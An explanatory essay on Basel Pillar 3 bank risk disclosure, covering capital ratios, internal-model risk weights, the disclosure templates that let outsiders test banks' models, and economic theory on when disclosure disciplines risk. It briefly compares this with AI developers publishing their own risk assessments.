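# Bank risk disclosure under Basel Pillar 3 as a model for publishing AI risk assessments

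## How publishing risk figures is meant to restrain banks

Pillar 3 of the Basel bank rules requires banks to publish figures about their risks, their capital and the models they use to measure risk. Regulators hope that investors and lenders who see these figures will charge a risky bank more for funding, or give it less, and that the bank will then take more care.

The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of bank supervisors and central banks formed in 1975. The Committee cannot legislate, so its members agree on a standard and then propose it at home. In the United States, three federal regulators write the capital rules and often model them on the Basel agreements (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

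The Basel Committee's *Basel II* (2004) made public disclosure a formal part of the framework, as the third of three pillars. Pillar 1 sets a minimum amount of capital. Under Pillar 2, supervisory review, the bank assesses how much capital its risks require, and the supervisor examines that assessment and expects the bank to hold more than the minimum. The Committee wanted the rules in force by the end of 2006, or 2007 for the most advanced methods. *Pillar 3 disclosures* (Calver and Owladi, 2017) dates full implementation in the United Kingdom to 2008, when the financial crisis had already begun.

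Basel II also let banks with approved systems use their own risk assessments in calculating how much capital they needed. Under the previous accord, of 1988, regulators had fixed the risk weights. The Basel Committee had argued in a 2003 draft that disclosure mattered more where internal methods gave banks more discretion over their capital requirements.

### Capital, risk weights and models

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses. Most of it is shareholders' money, and some is long-term debt that ranks behind deposits for repayment. A bank that funds 100 of loans with 92 of deposits and 8 of capital can lose 8 on the loans and still repay every depositor.

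A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets (RWA). To calculate RWA, the bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight and adds up the results, so a loan of 100 with a weight of 50% counts as 50. Total capital must be at least 8% of RWA. Basel II kept this minimum from the 1988 accord, and it remains in the Basel Committee's *RBC20 Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements*, with extra buffers on top.

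A bank that wants a better capital ratio can raise capital or reduce its risk-weighted assets (RWA). It can reduce RWA by lending to safer borrowers or by lowering its risk estimates for the borrowers it already has, and readers can't tell which from the ratio alone. RWA density, which is RWA divided by total assets, has the same problem as a rough measure of a bank's reported risk. A density of 30% might reflect a book full of safe mortgages or a model that underestimates risk. The leverage requirement is cruder but avoids this problem because it generally compares capital with total assets regardless of their risk, so lower risk weights don't help a bank meet it.

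Under the standardised approach, the regulator fixes the risk weights. The Basel Committee's *CRE20 Standardised approach*, for example, sets a weight of 0% for claims on governments with a top credit rating and 150% for claims on those rated below B–. A bank may instead use its own internal model, but only with its supervisor's explicit approval.

The bank's main estimate for a loan is the probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower defaults within a year. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default, after recoveries. The calculation also uses the loan's size and remaining maturity. In the simpler "foundation" version of the internal approach, the regulator sets LGD for ordinary unsecured loans, so PD is the number that depends most on the bank's judgment.

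Value at risk (VaR), a measure of trading risk, is the loss that a trading book should exceed on only a stated share of days, such as 1%. If a bank reports a one-day VaR of 10 million at that level, it should lose more than 10 million on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. Basel II based capital requirements for trading on a ten-day VaR. The current rules, in the Basel Committee's *MAR33 Internal models approach*, instead use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, but keep VaR as a check on the model.

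That check is a backtest, which compares a model's past predictions with what then happened. Supervisors count the exceptions, the days on which the loss exceeded VaR. Under the Basel Committee's scheme, a model with up to four exceptions in a year is in the green zone. Five to nine put it in the amber zone, where the supervisor raises the capital requirement, and ten or more put it in the red zone, where the increase is largest. Even with 250 observations a year, the test is fairly imprecise. If exceptions are independent from day to day, an accurate model with a 1% chance of an exception each day has about an 11% chance of leaving the green zone. A model that is supposed to have that 1% chance but actually has a 2% chance would still stay in the green zone about 44% of the time.

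### A worked example

Suppose a bank has 100 of loans to large companies, backed by 8 of capital. The loans have a maturity of 2.5 years and a loss given default of 45%, and the bank estimates their probability of default at 1%. The Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a set of tables from Basel II, gives such loans a risk weight of 92.32%. Risk-weighted assets are therefore about 92, and the capital ratio is about 8.7%. If the bank then revises its model and the estimated probability of default falls to 0.5%, the risk weight drops to 69.61% and the capital ratio rises to about 11.5%, even though the loans and the capital are unchanged.

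The formula behind those weights starts from a very bad year, of a kind that should come once in a thousand. The share of borrowers who default in such a year is

$$N\left(\frac{G(PD)+\sqrt{R}\;G(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $G$ is its inverse, and $R$ is a correlation that expresses how strongly borrowers get into trouble together. The regulator fixes $R$ as a function of PD (about 19% when the PD is 1%). The bank multiplies the bad-year default rate by LGD to get a loss. It then subtracts the loss it expects in an average year, because, as the Basel Committee's *CRE31 IRB approach* explains, RWA are there to cover unexpected losses. A maturity adjustment gives the capital requirement, and multiplying by 12.5, the inverse of 8%, turns that requirement into a risk weight.

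| Per 100 of loans | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults in the very bad year | 14.0 | 9.8 |
| Loss at 45% LGD | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| Loss beyond the expected loss | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Capital requirement, after the maturity adjustment | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| RWA | 92.3 | 69.6 |
| Capital ratio with 8 of capital | 8.7% | 11.5% |

Halving the probability of default (PD) from 1% to 0.5% cuts the capital requirement by about a quarter. At the 8% minimum, a bank with 8 units of capital can then hold about 144 units of these loans instead of about 108.

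Checking a bank's estimate against actual defaults takes a long time, because a loan book yields one default rate a year where a trading desk yields 250 daily results, and defaults cluster in bad years. On the formula's own assumptions, a large portfolio with a true PD of 1% will show a default rate of about 0.5% or less in half of all years. A bank that had wrongly halved its estimate from 1% to 0.5% could therefore take an ordinary year as confirmation. Optimistic modelling, which reports less risk than the evidence supports, can result from a short run of data and a preference for the more convenient reading, without any bad faith.

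The Committee has since limited such choices. For most corporate loans, the Basel Committee's *CRE32 IRB approach* sets a minimum PD of 0.05%, and it lowers the fixed LGD on unsecured senior loans to non-financial companies to 40%. The lower LGD reduces the risk weights, but halving the PD still cuts them by about a quarter. An output floor also prevents a bank's RWA from falling below 72.5% of what the standardised approaches would give. In the Basel Committee's illustration, a bank whose chosen methods produce RWA of 76, against 140 under the standardised approaches, must use 101.5. These floors cap the benefit of an optimistic model, but above them somebody still has to judge whether a PD of 1% or 0.5% is more accurate.

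### From publication to restraint

Supervisors make that judgment first, and they have more information than anyone else outside the bank. Calver and Owladi, both at the Bank of England, distinguish the regulatory returns that banks file privately with supervisors from the figures they publish under Pillar 3. Publication lets others judge the bank too. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2003) listed these as the bank's customers, its trading counterparties and the investors in its securities, and presented their scrutiny as a complement to the supervisors' own.

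Market discipline means that outsiders monitor a firm's risk and influence it through prices, funding or their decisions as customers. In *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies*, Bliss and Flannery (2001) argued that these two steps should be kept separate. Monitoring means that investors understand changes in a firm's condition and promptly build them into its share and bond prices. Influence means that managers respond to a fall in those prices by correcting whatever went wrong. Economists often treat the two as one, but the difference matters for policy because investors could price a bank's risk perfectly without its managers changing anything in response.

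The Basel Committee's *Enhancing Bank Transparency* (1998) describes how disclosure should put pressure on risky banks. Bondholders who see a bank taking on more risk sell its bonds, the price falls, and the bank has to pay more the next time it borrows. Trading partners demand more collateral or do less business with it. Depositors whose money is not fully insured take it elsewhere, and in the extreme case nobody will deal with the bank on any terms. Much of the benefit is supposed to come earlier, because managers who know that outsiders will see their risks have a reason to be careful from the start.

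Suppose the bank in the example publishes a PD of 0.5%. An analyst might notice that rivals report 1% for similar companies, or that defaults among the bank's borrowers over a decade averaged well above its estimates, and conclude that its capital ratio is really closer to 8.7% than 11.5%. Bond investors would then ask for a higher yield. The increase in funding costs would offset what the bank saves in capital by using the optimistic estimate, giving it a reason to revise the estimate.

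Calver and Owladi distinguish disclosure, which is providing information, from transparency, which also requires that the information be reliable and that the market be able to interpret and use it. A bank that publishes a probability of default of 0.5% has made a disclosure even if the estimate is poor. The Basel Committee drew much the same distinction in 1998, adding that published figures must rest on sound measurement principles, properly applied.

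Crockett (2001), in *Market discipline and financial stability*, a speech he gave as head of the Bank for International Settlements, named four prerequisites for market discipline: sufficient information, the ability to process it, the right incentives, and mechanisms for exercising discipline. Bliss and Flannery's second step adds managers who respond. Put together, that makes five conditions:

1. Informative figures. The published numbers have to let a reader tell a cautious model from an optimistic one. Crockett thought markets chronically short of such information, since whoever produces it bears the cost and the benefits spread to everyone. Banks also have legitimate reasons to hold some of it back, among them their customers' privacy and the value of their own methods.

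2. Able readers. Ordinary depositors may lack the training to follow a bank's disclosures. Professionals do better, but in Crockett's view they are much better at ranking banks against each other than at judging the risk of the whole system, and measures of risk tend to look lowest near the peak of a boom. If every bank is optimistic in the same way, comparing them will not reveal it.

3. A stake. Readers need something to lose. Deposit insurance and the expectation of a government rescue both reduce what they stand to lose, and with it the reason to read at all. Shareholders are an awkward case: when a bank is close to failure they have little left to lose and may welcome a gamble.

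4. A lever. Readers must be able to raise the bank's costs or withhold funds, and early enough to matter. Crockett warned that funding costs may rise only after the dangerous positions have built up, and that cuts in the volume of funding, though more effective, may also come too late.

5. A firm that responds. Shareholders have to press the board, the board has to press the executives, and so on down to the people who make the loans and build the models. The 1998 report pointed to pay as a weak link, since an executive who gambles may collect a large bonus if it works and lose only a job if it doesn't.

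The process stops if any step fails, for example if the figures are uninformative or the bank's creditors all expect a rescue. Pillar 3 mainly addresses the supply of information. *Evaluating the Policy Implications of the Other Two Pillars of Basel II* makes this a central criticism, arguing that the disclosure rules are costly and do nothing to create the other conditions market discipline requires. The Basel Committee had already conceded part of this point, acknowledging that several of the obstacles come from policies such as deposit insurance, which governments adopt for other reasons and disclosure rules do not remove.

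Developers of advanced AI systems now publish risk assessments that raise a similar problem. In them, a developer argues how likely its models are to contribute to severe harm, relying largely on its own tests and its own judgment of what the results mean. As with a bank's PD, the party that makes the estimate gains from a low one, because a finding of high risk could delay a product or force the developer to pay for more safeguards. The bank's estimate is probably easier to check, because it is a number with a fixed definition that goes into a public formula, and over enough years it can be compared with actual defaults. The AI developer is often judging kinds of harm that have little or no track record, and no agreed formula converts its judgment into a reserve it must hold.

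## What a Pillar 3 report reveals about a bank's models

The Basel Committee has said that Pillar 3 reports gave readers too little information in the years around the financial crisis. It has since rewritten the rules several times, and the reports now include some real tests of a bank's models.

### From free-form reports to fixed tables

Under the 2004 rules, banks had to cover a list of subjects that included capital, credit and trading risks, and securitisations (loans packaged into bonds). There were no templates, so one bank could sort its corporate loans into seven risk grades and another into twenty. Calver and Owladi argue that this freedom made it harder to compare banks and easier for banks to obfuscate. The Committee extended the list in 2009, mainly on securitisation, and later decided to overhaul the framework completely. Calver and Owladi quote its verdict that the old framework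 had "failed to promote the identification of a bank's material risks". The framework had also left investors without enough comparable information to judge one bank's capital against another's.

The 2004 design had barely come into force when the crisis began, so the crisis was a poor test of it. But the lack of a common format would have been a weakness in any conditions.

While the Committee worked on its overhaul, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, set up the Enhanced Disclosure Task Force in 2012. Its members came from banks, investors, rating agencies and audit firms. Calver and Owladi recount that its first report found banks published so much disjointed material, often in vague or legalistic language, that readers struggled to find what mattered. The task force made 32 recommendations, and banks scored themselves on how many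 they followed. The scores rose steadily, but in 2015 the task force's own group of users reviewed them and found less compliance than the banks had reported, especially on credit risk. Some of the gap may be honest disagreement about what counts as following a recommendation, but the banks scored themselves generously even though no capital requirement depended on the scores.

The Basel Committee's *Revised Pillar 3 disclosure requirements* (2015) introduced templates with common definitions, some of them in a fixed format, from the end of 2016. One of its main aims was to make internal models more transparent. For credit risk, banks had previously filled in five flexible tables, and the new requirements added ten templates. In 2017 the Committee added a one-page dashboard of key ratios and gathered its scattered disclosure rules into one framework. Its *Pillar 3 disclosure requirements*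 (2018) then added a comparison between the risk-weighted assets (RWA) that a bank's models produce and those the standardised approach would give.

National regulators are still implementing the Pillar 3 disclosure standards. India's central bank issued its final version of the standards in July 2026 but has yet to issue the templates for market risk, operational risk and the leverage ratio, according to *RBI Updates Basel Pillar 3 Disclosure Framework for Banks* (2026).

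### Checking a credit model from outside

Twice a year, a bank that uses internal models fills in template CR6, one of the current credit templates in the Basel Committee's *DIS40 Credit risk*. The bank sorts each portfolio, such as corporate loans or mortgages, into eight fixed bands by probability of default (PD), from below 0.15% up to loans already in default. For each band it reports the amount lent, the number of borrowers, the average PD, the average loss given default (LGD), the average maturity and the resulting RWA. These figures include most of the risk-weight formula's inputs and its output, so an analyst can rerun the formula, at least roughly, and see how a higher PD would change the RWA.

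CR6 also lets readers compare banks on one scale. Suppose one bank has 60% of its corporate lending in the safest band and a rival has 35%. Either the first bank has better borrowers or its model rates similar borrowers as safer. Readers can't tell which from averages over a whole corporate portfolio, because the portfolio may mix large exporters with small builders in several countries.

Every quarter, banks must publish Template CR8, which divides the change in their RWA among causes such as the size of the loan book, the quality of the assets, model updates, changes in regulation and currency movements. The bank in the worked example cut its RWA from about 92 to about 70 by halving its PD estimate, so it would report the fall of almost 23 under model updates. An analyst who saw that fall, with no change in the loans themselves, would ask the bank's management why the model had changed.

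CR8 might not reveal overly optimistic ratings from an existing model, because the bank estimates the amounts and assesses "asset quality" itself. If the model wrongly moves borrowers into better grades one at a time, RWA falls and the bank records the fall as an improvement in asset quality.

### Predicted and actual defaults

CR9 comes closest to a direct test of the bank's models. In it, the bank compares its PDs with the defaults that followed each year and reports an average default rate over at least five years. The table below shows part of a CR9 for an invented bank's corporate loans.

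| PD range | Average PD, by borrower | Borrowers at start of year | Defaults in the year | Of which new borrowers | Five-year average default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% to <0.30% | 0.20% | 2,000 | 3 | 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.30% to <0.80% | 0.50% | 2,000 | 11 | 2 | 1.00% |
| 0.80% to <2.50% | 1.50% | 1,000 | 18 | 2 | 1.90% |

An analyst would first exclude the new borrowers, who were not on the books when the year began. That leaves 28 defaults. Multiplying each PD by the number of borrowers gives 4, 10 and 15 predicted defaults, or 29 in all, so the model looks excellent on the latest year alone.

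In the five-year column, however, all three rates are above the predictions, and the middle band's rate is double its prediction. If the bank has 20 billion of loans in that band, with the same LGD and maturity as in the earlier example, raising the PD from 0.5% to 1% would add about 4.5 billion to its RWA.

The model may underestimate defaults, or the bank may have been unlucky. The borrowers all live through the same economy, so 10,000 borrower-years are much weaker evidence than 10,000 independent observations would be. Under the correlation that the capital formula assumes, and treating the five years as independent, a large portfolio with a true PD of 0.5% would show a five-year average default rate of 1% or more about one time in ten. Downturns often last longer than a year, which makes such a run more likely. The three bands aren't independent evidence either, since the same recession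 would hit them all.

If other banks lent to similar companies over the same five years and their defaults were close to their predictions, a bad economy is a weak explanation for one bank's low estimates. A reader can also check the bank's older reports to see whether its estimates were repeatedly too low. A bank that has filled in CR9 since the end of 2016 could have published ten such reports by now.

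Banks have some latitude in how they fill in CR9. Its format is flexible, and it covers only the "key" models, which the bank selects, though the bank must explain its selection and state what share of RWA those models cover. A bank may average defaults over more than five years if that matches its own risk management. Basel Committee guidance in an earlier version of the chapter also lets a bank backtest over a period other than the calendar year if it discloses the dates. These allowances are reasonable, but they mean two banks' tables may not be directly comparable. In a separate table, CRE, the bank must explain the gaps between its PDs and actual default rates for at least the last three periods, and this explanation will often be the most useful part for an analyst to challenge.

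### Modelled and standardised risk weights

CR9 compares a model with the bank's own history, and templates CMS1 and CMS2 compare it with the regulator's fixed weights. The Basel Committee illustrated CMS1 with an invented bank. Here are its figures, with the categories that use no models combined into one row:

| RWA | From models | From standardised approaches | Total reported | If fully standardised |
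|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 50 | 10 | 60 | 110 |
| Counterparty risk on derivatives and similar trades | 10 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Securitisations | 5 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| Market risk | 15 | 25 | 40 | 55 |
| Other | 0 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 80 | 85 | 165 | 238 |

The bank reports RWA of 165, and without its models the figure would be 238. Credit risk accounts for 50 of that difference of 73. If the 10 of credit RWA that is already standardised stays the same, the other 50 would become 100, so the models halve the risk weights on that portion. With capital of 16.5, the bank would have a capital ratio of 10% using its own models and 6.9% using the regulator's weights. The output floor, at its full 72.5%, would raise RWA to about 173 and lower the ratio to 9.6%.

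A large gap doesn't prove that a model is optimistic, because standardised weights are crude and a bank with unusually safe borrowers should have modelled weights well below them. The comparison is more informative in CMS2, which breaks credit risk down by type of loan. If one bank's models cut the standardised weight on mortgages by half while its competitors' models cut it by a third, that bank should explain the difference.

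The two templates are also recent, and investors in the 2008 crisis had nothing comparable. The Basel Committee planned them for 2022, and the version in its current framework dates from January 2023.

### Trading models

The 2015 rules required banks to publish backtests of their trading risk models twice a year. Template MR4 compared value at risk (VaR) with actual gains and losses. A reader who counted six exceptions in a year (days when the loss exceeded VaR) could tell that the model fell in the supervisors' amber zone.

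Several years of such reports would make a much better test than one. Over 1,000 trading days, a model with the intended 1% chance of an exception should have about 10, and a model whose real chance is 2% should have about 20. If exceptions are independent from day to day, a reader who flags any model with 16 or more will wrongly flag the accurate model about 5% of the time and correctly flag the bad one about 85% of the time. Outsiders can't test the model for any credit portfolio this reliably.

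The Basel Committee kept MR4, the template that compares a bank's value-at-risk estimates with its gains and losses, only for the first phase of its reforms. None of the Committee's current market-risk templates is devoted to this comparison, although national rules may still require it. *Revisions to market risk disclosure requirements* also deleted a separate table on the structure of trading desks and moved the general description into another table. Supervisors still backtest the models, so it is outside readers who lose information.

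### What supervisors can see and readers can't

None of these templates includes individual loans. If two banks lend to the same company and one assigns it half the PD that the other does, a supervisor with both banks' loan data can see the disagreement. A reader of CR6 can't, because each bank reports only averages. Banks also don't publish the model's code or its validation report, in which specialists assess whether the model works.

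Euro-area banks report validation results to their supervisor, the European Central Bank (ECB). The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) cover PD, LGD and the credit conversion factor, which is the share of an unused credit line that a borrower is likely to have drawn by the time of default. The public backtest in CR9 covers only PD, even though the capital requirement is proportional to LGD. If a bank that is allowed to estimate its own LGD puts it at 36% when 45% would be right, its RWA falls by a fifth, and CR9 does not show the error.

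Calver and Owladi measured the gap more broadly by checking whether the data in each template that UK banks filed privately were also public. About two thirds of the accounting templates overlapped significantly with the annual report. Much less of the data in the regulatory capital returns was public, and internal credit models were one of the areas where supervisors received a far greater range of figures. Where public and private data covered the same topics, the private data were usually more detailed. The comparison dates from 2017, before the CMS templates, so the gap has probably narrowed a little.

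Some of this information is kept private to protect customers' privacy and trade secrets, and because news of a bank's emergency borrowing from the central bank could start a run. But the banks also help decide what is made public. When they objected in 2018 that parts of a draft on derivatives risk were proprietary, the Basel Committee removed the description of their risk management strategies, among other items. American practice suggests that regulators could publish more. Calver and Owladi point out that US regulators post most of the data from banks' quarterly "Call Reports" on a public website after a delay, though those reports contain mainly accounting data and are generally less detailed than the European returns.

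### How reliable the published figures are

Banks did not report comparable data at first, even with common templates. *The open data revolution in banking falls short*, a commentary on the financial news site Risk.net, describes a review by the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator. Some banks had left mandatory templates partly or wholly blank without explanation, and some had put their reports in hard-to-find places on their websites. Banks also calculated changes between periods in different ways, which is a serious problem for anyone using CR8 to look for model updates. The authority was preparing stricter rules at the time, so European reports may well have improved since.

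Assurance about Pillar 3 figures comes mainly from the bank itself. Its board must approve a formal disclosure policy, and at least one senior officer must attest in writing that the bank prepared the figures under the controls the board agreed. India's 2026 rules also require a board-approved policy and an internal review. Calver and Owladi suggested adding an external audit, which UK insurers already needed for parts of their equivalent report. They cited research finding that investors used annual reports more when they believed an auditor had checked the information.

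An audit would catch blank cells and copying errors, and there is some room for such errors. UK Finance (2026), a response to the Basel Committee from the British banking trade body, mentions that firms handle late changes by editing the final PDF by hand. Neither such an audit nor the officer's signature would show that a PD of 0.5% should have been 1%. The attestation will still be true if the bank follows all its controls and enters an optimistic estimate in the right cell.

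### Who reads the reports

The Pillar 3 reports of the six largest UK banks and building societies grew steadily longer between 2008 and 2016, according to Calver and Owladi, who warned that useful information can get lost in the growing volume of data. The framework now has 82 templates and tables.

The Basel Committee's *Machine-readable Pillar 3 disclosure* (2025) proposes to make these disclosures easier to use. Most banks publish them only as PDFs, which the Committee argues makes the figures difficult to combine and compare. Under the proposal, at least 60 of the 67 templates that contain numbers would also appear in a standard format that software can read, free of charge and without a login. Each country could choose whether banks post the data themselves or send them to a central database.

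UK Finance replied that hardly anyone would benefit. Its members reported very low traffic to their Pillar 3 pages and said most users look at only a few tables. Rating agencies, which do use the data, can already ask a bank for a convenient file but seldom do. Some of them told the Committee that they were extracting figures from the PDFs with AI tools. UK Finance expected such tools to improve faster than the Committee could introduce its new format.

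UK Finance represents the firms that would have to pay for the plan, which it thinks would cost the larger banks millions of pounds each, and it gives no traffic figures. Traffic may also be low partly because the format is inconvenient. A small readership could be enough if it includes the rating agencies and a few large bond investors whose decisions affect a bank's funding costs. Even so, the reply is awkward for the theory behind Pillar 3, because it suggests that most of the templates have almost no readers. Some of the industry did support the plan's aim and phased approach, including GFMA, a global association for financial markets, and two other industry bodies.

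UK Finance has a stronger case on comparability. Data users told the Committee that their main difficulty was that countries define the same item differently, and a new file format won't change that. Also, 36 of the 67 templates have a flexible layout. One of them is CR9, the most direct public test of a credit model, which would therefore remain hard to compare across banks. CR6, CR8 and the two CMS templates have fixed formats and would gain more.

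The Committee took comments until March 2026. It planned to issue a final standard by the end of that year and apply it from January 2029, but by early December it had apparently not published one.

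## Economic theory on when disclosure restrains risk and when it does harm

In 1981, two economists each showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality will usually do so, even when the proof is unflattering and no law requires it. If that held for banks, regulators would hardly need Pillar 3.

### Why silence counts as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with a box of apples. The buyer knows only that the box holds between zero and 100 apples, while the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say nothing or promise "at least" some number, but can't lie, because the buyer will count the apples later. A seller who promises at least six must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would promise seven to get a higher price. By the same reasoning, a sensible buyer assumes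 the box is empty if the seller promises nothing.

To illustrate what economists call unravelling, suppose five banks are identical except for the true probability of default (PD) on their loans. Lenders know the five PDs but not which bank has which, so they charge each bank according to the PD they expect it to have. Any bank can prove its PD at no cost.

| PDs of the banks still silent | PD lenders assume for them | Banks that gain by proving their PD |
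|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% and 1% |
| 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 2%, 2.5% | 2.25% | 2% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | None |

The worst bank never says a word, but lenders charge it for 2.5% anyway.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal data but not misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman holds back is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom stated that this result requires a buyer who can check the salesman's statements and detect when he is withholding something.

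Outsiders often can't tell whether a silent bank lacks usable evidence about its own PD or is hiding bad news. Suppose each of the five banks has an even chance of lacking that evidence. Lenders will then assume a PD of about 1.7% for any silent bank. Banks that can prove a PD of 1.5% or less will do so, but the two riskiest will stay silent even if they have evidence, and will pay too little interest for their risk.

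Unravelling also stops early if proof is expensive. A bank that publishes details of its models may help competitors copy them, which economists call a proprietary cost. In the table, the bank with a PD of 2% gains only a quarter of a percentage point by proving it, so a modest cost would deter it from disclosing. In *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, Goldstein and Sapra (2013) argue that regulators should give this cost little weight, because the disclosing bank's losses are largely its competitors' gains. That seems right for models that already exist, though a bank might invest less in a better model if it expected competitors to learn the details.

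Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few pieces of data, in which case the salesman shows the most favourable ones. Fixed templates help here because the regulator, not the bank, chooses the figures. Calver and Owladi add that voluntary disclosure also falls short because banks have no way to agree on a comparable format, and because their incentive to obscure bad figures may grow in a crisis, when readers need the figures most.

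### Estimates that nobody can check

A buyer can check the apple seller's number by counting, but a PD is an estimate, and the bank that makes it gains from a low one. If the five banks could publish any PD they liked, all of them would publish 0.5%. Lenders would learn nothing and would assume 1.5% for every bank, so the safest bank would pay too much to borrow and the riskiest would pay too little. Grossman likewise found that sellers who can neither prove their quality nor offer a warranty all get the same price.

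Real banks have less freedom than that, because a supervisor approves the model and its estimates can eventually be compared with actual defaults. Suppose a bank can defend any estimate down to half its true PD, perhaps by choosing data from a period with fewer defaults. If every bank published half its true PD, lenders could double the published figures. They can't do this when only some banks understate their PDs. A published PD of 1% might then come from a bank whose true PD is 1% or from one whose true PD is 2%. If lenders consider these equally likely, they will charge both banks as if their PD were 1.5%.

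The candid bank now pays for risk it doesn't have. If it published 0.5% instead, lenders would wonder whether its true PD was 0.5% or 1% and, by the same reasoning, charge it as if its PD were 0.75%. The lenders' sensible suspicion therefore gives the candid bank a reason to understate its risk too.

Mandatory disclosure doesn't solve the problem of optimistic estimates, because a bank that publishes an optimistic probability of default has already filled in the template. A rule can force a silent bank to publish its estimate, but unravelling could partly fix silence without a rule.

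Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, studied communication in which senders can falsify information but face a penalty for doing so. Under some conditions, one sender revealing more then leads the others to do the same. For banks, this suggests that a good outside source of information on the same borrowers would improve the banks' own figures, provided that the banks face a real penalty for shading them.

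Grossman proposed warranties as a substitute for proof of quality. A buyer can't easily check how well a car was built, but anyone can see whether it breaks down. If the manufacturer offers to pay for breakdowns, the buyer doesn't have to judge the workmanship, and should take anything less than a full warranty as a bad sign. Template CR9 lets outsiders compare a bank's PDs with actual defaults, but it doesn't oblige the bank to pay anyone when its estimates prove too low. Capital is closer to a warranty because the owners' money absorbs the first losses. But a bank with optimistic PDs needs less capital, so this protection shrinks as the bank underestimates its risk more.

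### Charging banks for the risk they take

Whether published information restrains a bank depends on what lenders do with it. Suppose a bank funds 100 of loans with 92 of borrowed money and 8 of capital. It can make prudent loans, which return 105 with certainty, or risky ones, which return 112 with a probability of 90% and 30 otherwise. The risky loans return 103.8 on average, less than the prudent ones. For simplicity, suppose also that the lenders only want to get their 92 back on average.

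| What the owners expect to have at the end | Prudent loans | Risky loans |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders see which loans the bank makes | 13.0 | 11.8 |
| Lenders can't see, and expect the risky loans | 6.1 | 11.8 |
| A government guarantees the lenders' money | 13.0 | 18.0 |

When lenders can see a bank's loans, they demand 98.9 if the loans are risky, to make up for the one time in ten when they recover only 30. The owners do better with prudent loans, so they choose them without being ordered to. When lenders can't see the loans, they assume the loans are risky and demand 98.9 from every bank. The owners then choose risky loans and end up with 11.8. Opacity hurts the owners too, because they would have had 13 if they could have proved that they were being prudent.

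Goldstein and Sapra give the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s as a case where lenders lacked such information. The savings and loans held fixed-rate mortgages, and the interest they paid on deposits rose above what the mortgages earned. They recorded the mortgages at original cost, so the losses appeared only gradually. Market values would have revealed the problem much earlier, though depositors might not have acted on it, since most of them were insured.

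Disclosure can also make capital requirements more effective. Suppose lenders only partly understand what the bank publishes, and charge it four fifths of the proper premium for risky loans. With 8 of capital, the owners still slightly prefer the risky loans, which give them 13.04, to the prudent ones, which give them 13. Raising the requirement to 12 makes them prefer the prudent loans, which then give them 17, while the risky ones give 16.96. Without any disclosure-based premium, 12 of capital would be far too little, because the risky loans would give the owners 21.6 and the prudent ones 17. The margins with the partial premium are tiny because the numbers were chosen to show the switch, but stricter disclosure also increases the safety gained from higher capital in formal models of banks competing for deposits.

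Those models assume that the capital requirement is a flat percentage, so a bank can't lower it by lowering its own risk estimates. When banks use internal models to set the requirement, however, an optimistic estimate of the probability of default can reduce both the required capital and the premium that lenders charge.

Publication may also restrain the supervisor. Goldstein and Sapra argue that a regulator who must publish stress-test results, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession, will find it harder to hide bad news and let a weak bank keep operating. This benefit doesn't depend on investors learning anything new about the bank. Pillar 3 could have a similar effect if outsiders used the figures to ask why a supervisor had approved a bank's risk model.

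### Readers with little reason to look

In the example, a guarantee changes the bank's choice even if the bank publishes every loan. The lenders will get their 92 back whatever happens, so they have no reason to charge more for risk, and the owners gain 5 by choosing the risky loans. Calver and Owladi describe efforts to make the threat of loss more credible through "bail-in" debt, which absorbs losses when a bank fails, and through plans for winding up large banks. If these reforms work, creditors should read the same disclosure templates more carefully.

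Creditors without a guarantee may still leave it to others to study a bank's disclosures. Suppose 1,000 investors each hold 1 million of a bank's bonds, and a proper study of its models would cost 200,000. If the study would save each investor 0.5% of their holding, it is worth 5 million to the group but only 5,000 to any one of them, so nobody pays for it. An investor with 50 million would gain 250,000 and might pay, which is why a few large bondholders could do more for market discipline than thousands of small ones. Rating agencies can spread the cost over many users, but those users then depend on the agency's judgment.

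Another problem for the large investor is that selling its bonds lowers the price, so everyone else learns roughly what the study found. Goldstein and Sapra warn that official disclosure can further reduce the reward for private research, since traders lose part of their information advantage. Disclosure can also increase that reward, because traders who face less uncertainty overall may trade more aggressively on what they know. Goldstein and Sapra conclude that disclosure is most clearly useful when it covers things traders couldn't have found out for themselves. On that view, CR9's default history is a better candidate for publication than a general description of the economy.

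### When secrecy protects a bank

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that information can make insurance impossible if it arrives before anyone has bought the insurance. Nobody will insure a house against a fire that everyone knows has already happened. Banks also insure each other, for example by holding deposits with one another that they can withdraw when their own customers want cash.

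Goldstein and Sapra explain the Hirshleifer effect with a model by Goldstein and Leitner, in which a bank suffers extra damage, such as a run, if its assets fall below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100 and four banks have assets worth 90, 96, 104 and 114. If nobody knows which bank is which, they can pool their assets so that each ends up with 101 and all four are safe. If a regulator publishes the values first, no one will pool with the two weak banks.

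In a bad year the banks' assets might be worth 80, 88, 94 and 106. The average is 92, so pooling all four banks would save none of them. A regulator could instead announce only that two particular banks, those with 94 and 106, are worth 100 on average. These two could then pool and survive, whereas full disclosure would leave the bank with 94 on its own. This works best if the banks don't know their own values, because a bank that knew it had 106 would be reluctant to pool. Pillar 3 doesn't allow such selective disclosure, since it requires each bank's figures in good years and bad.

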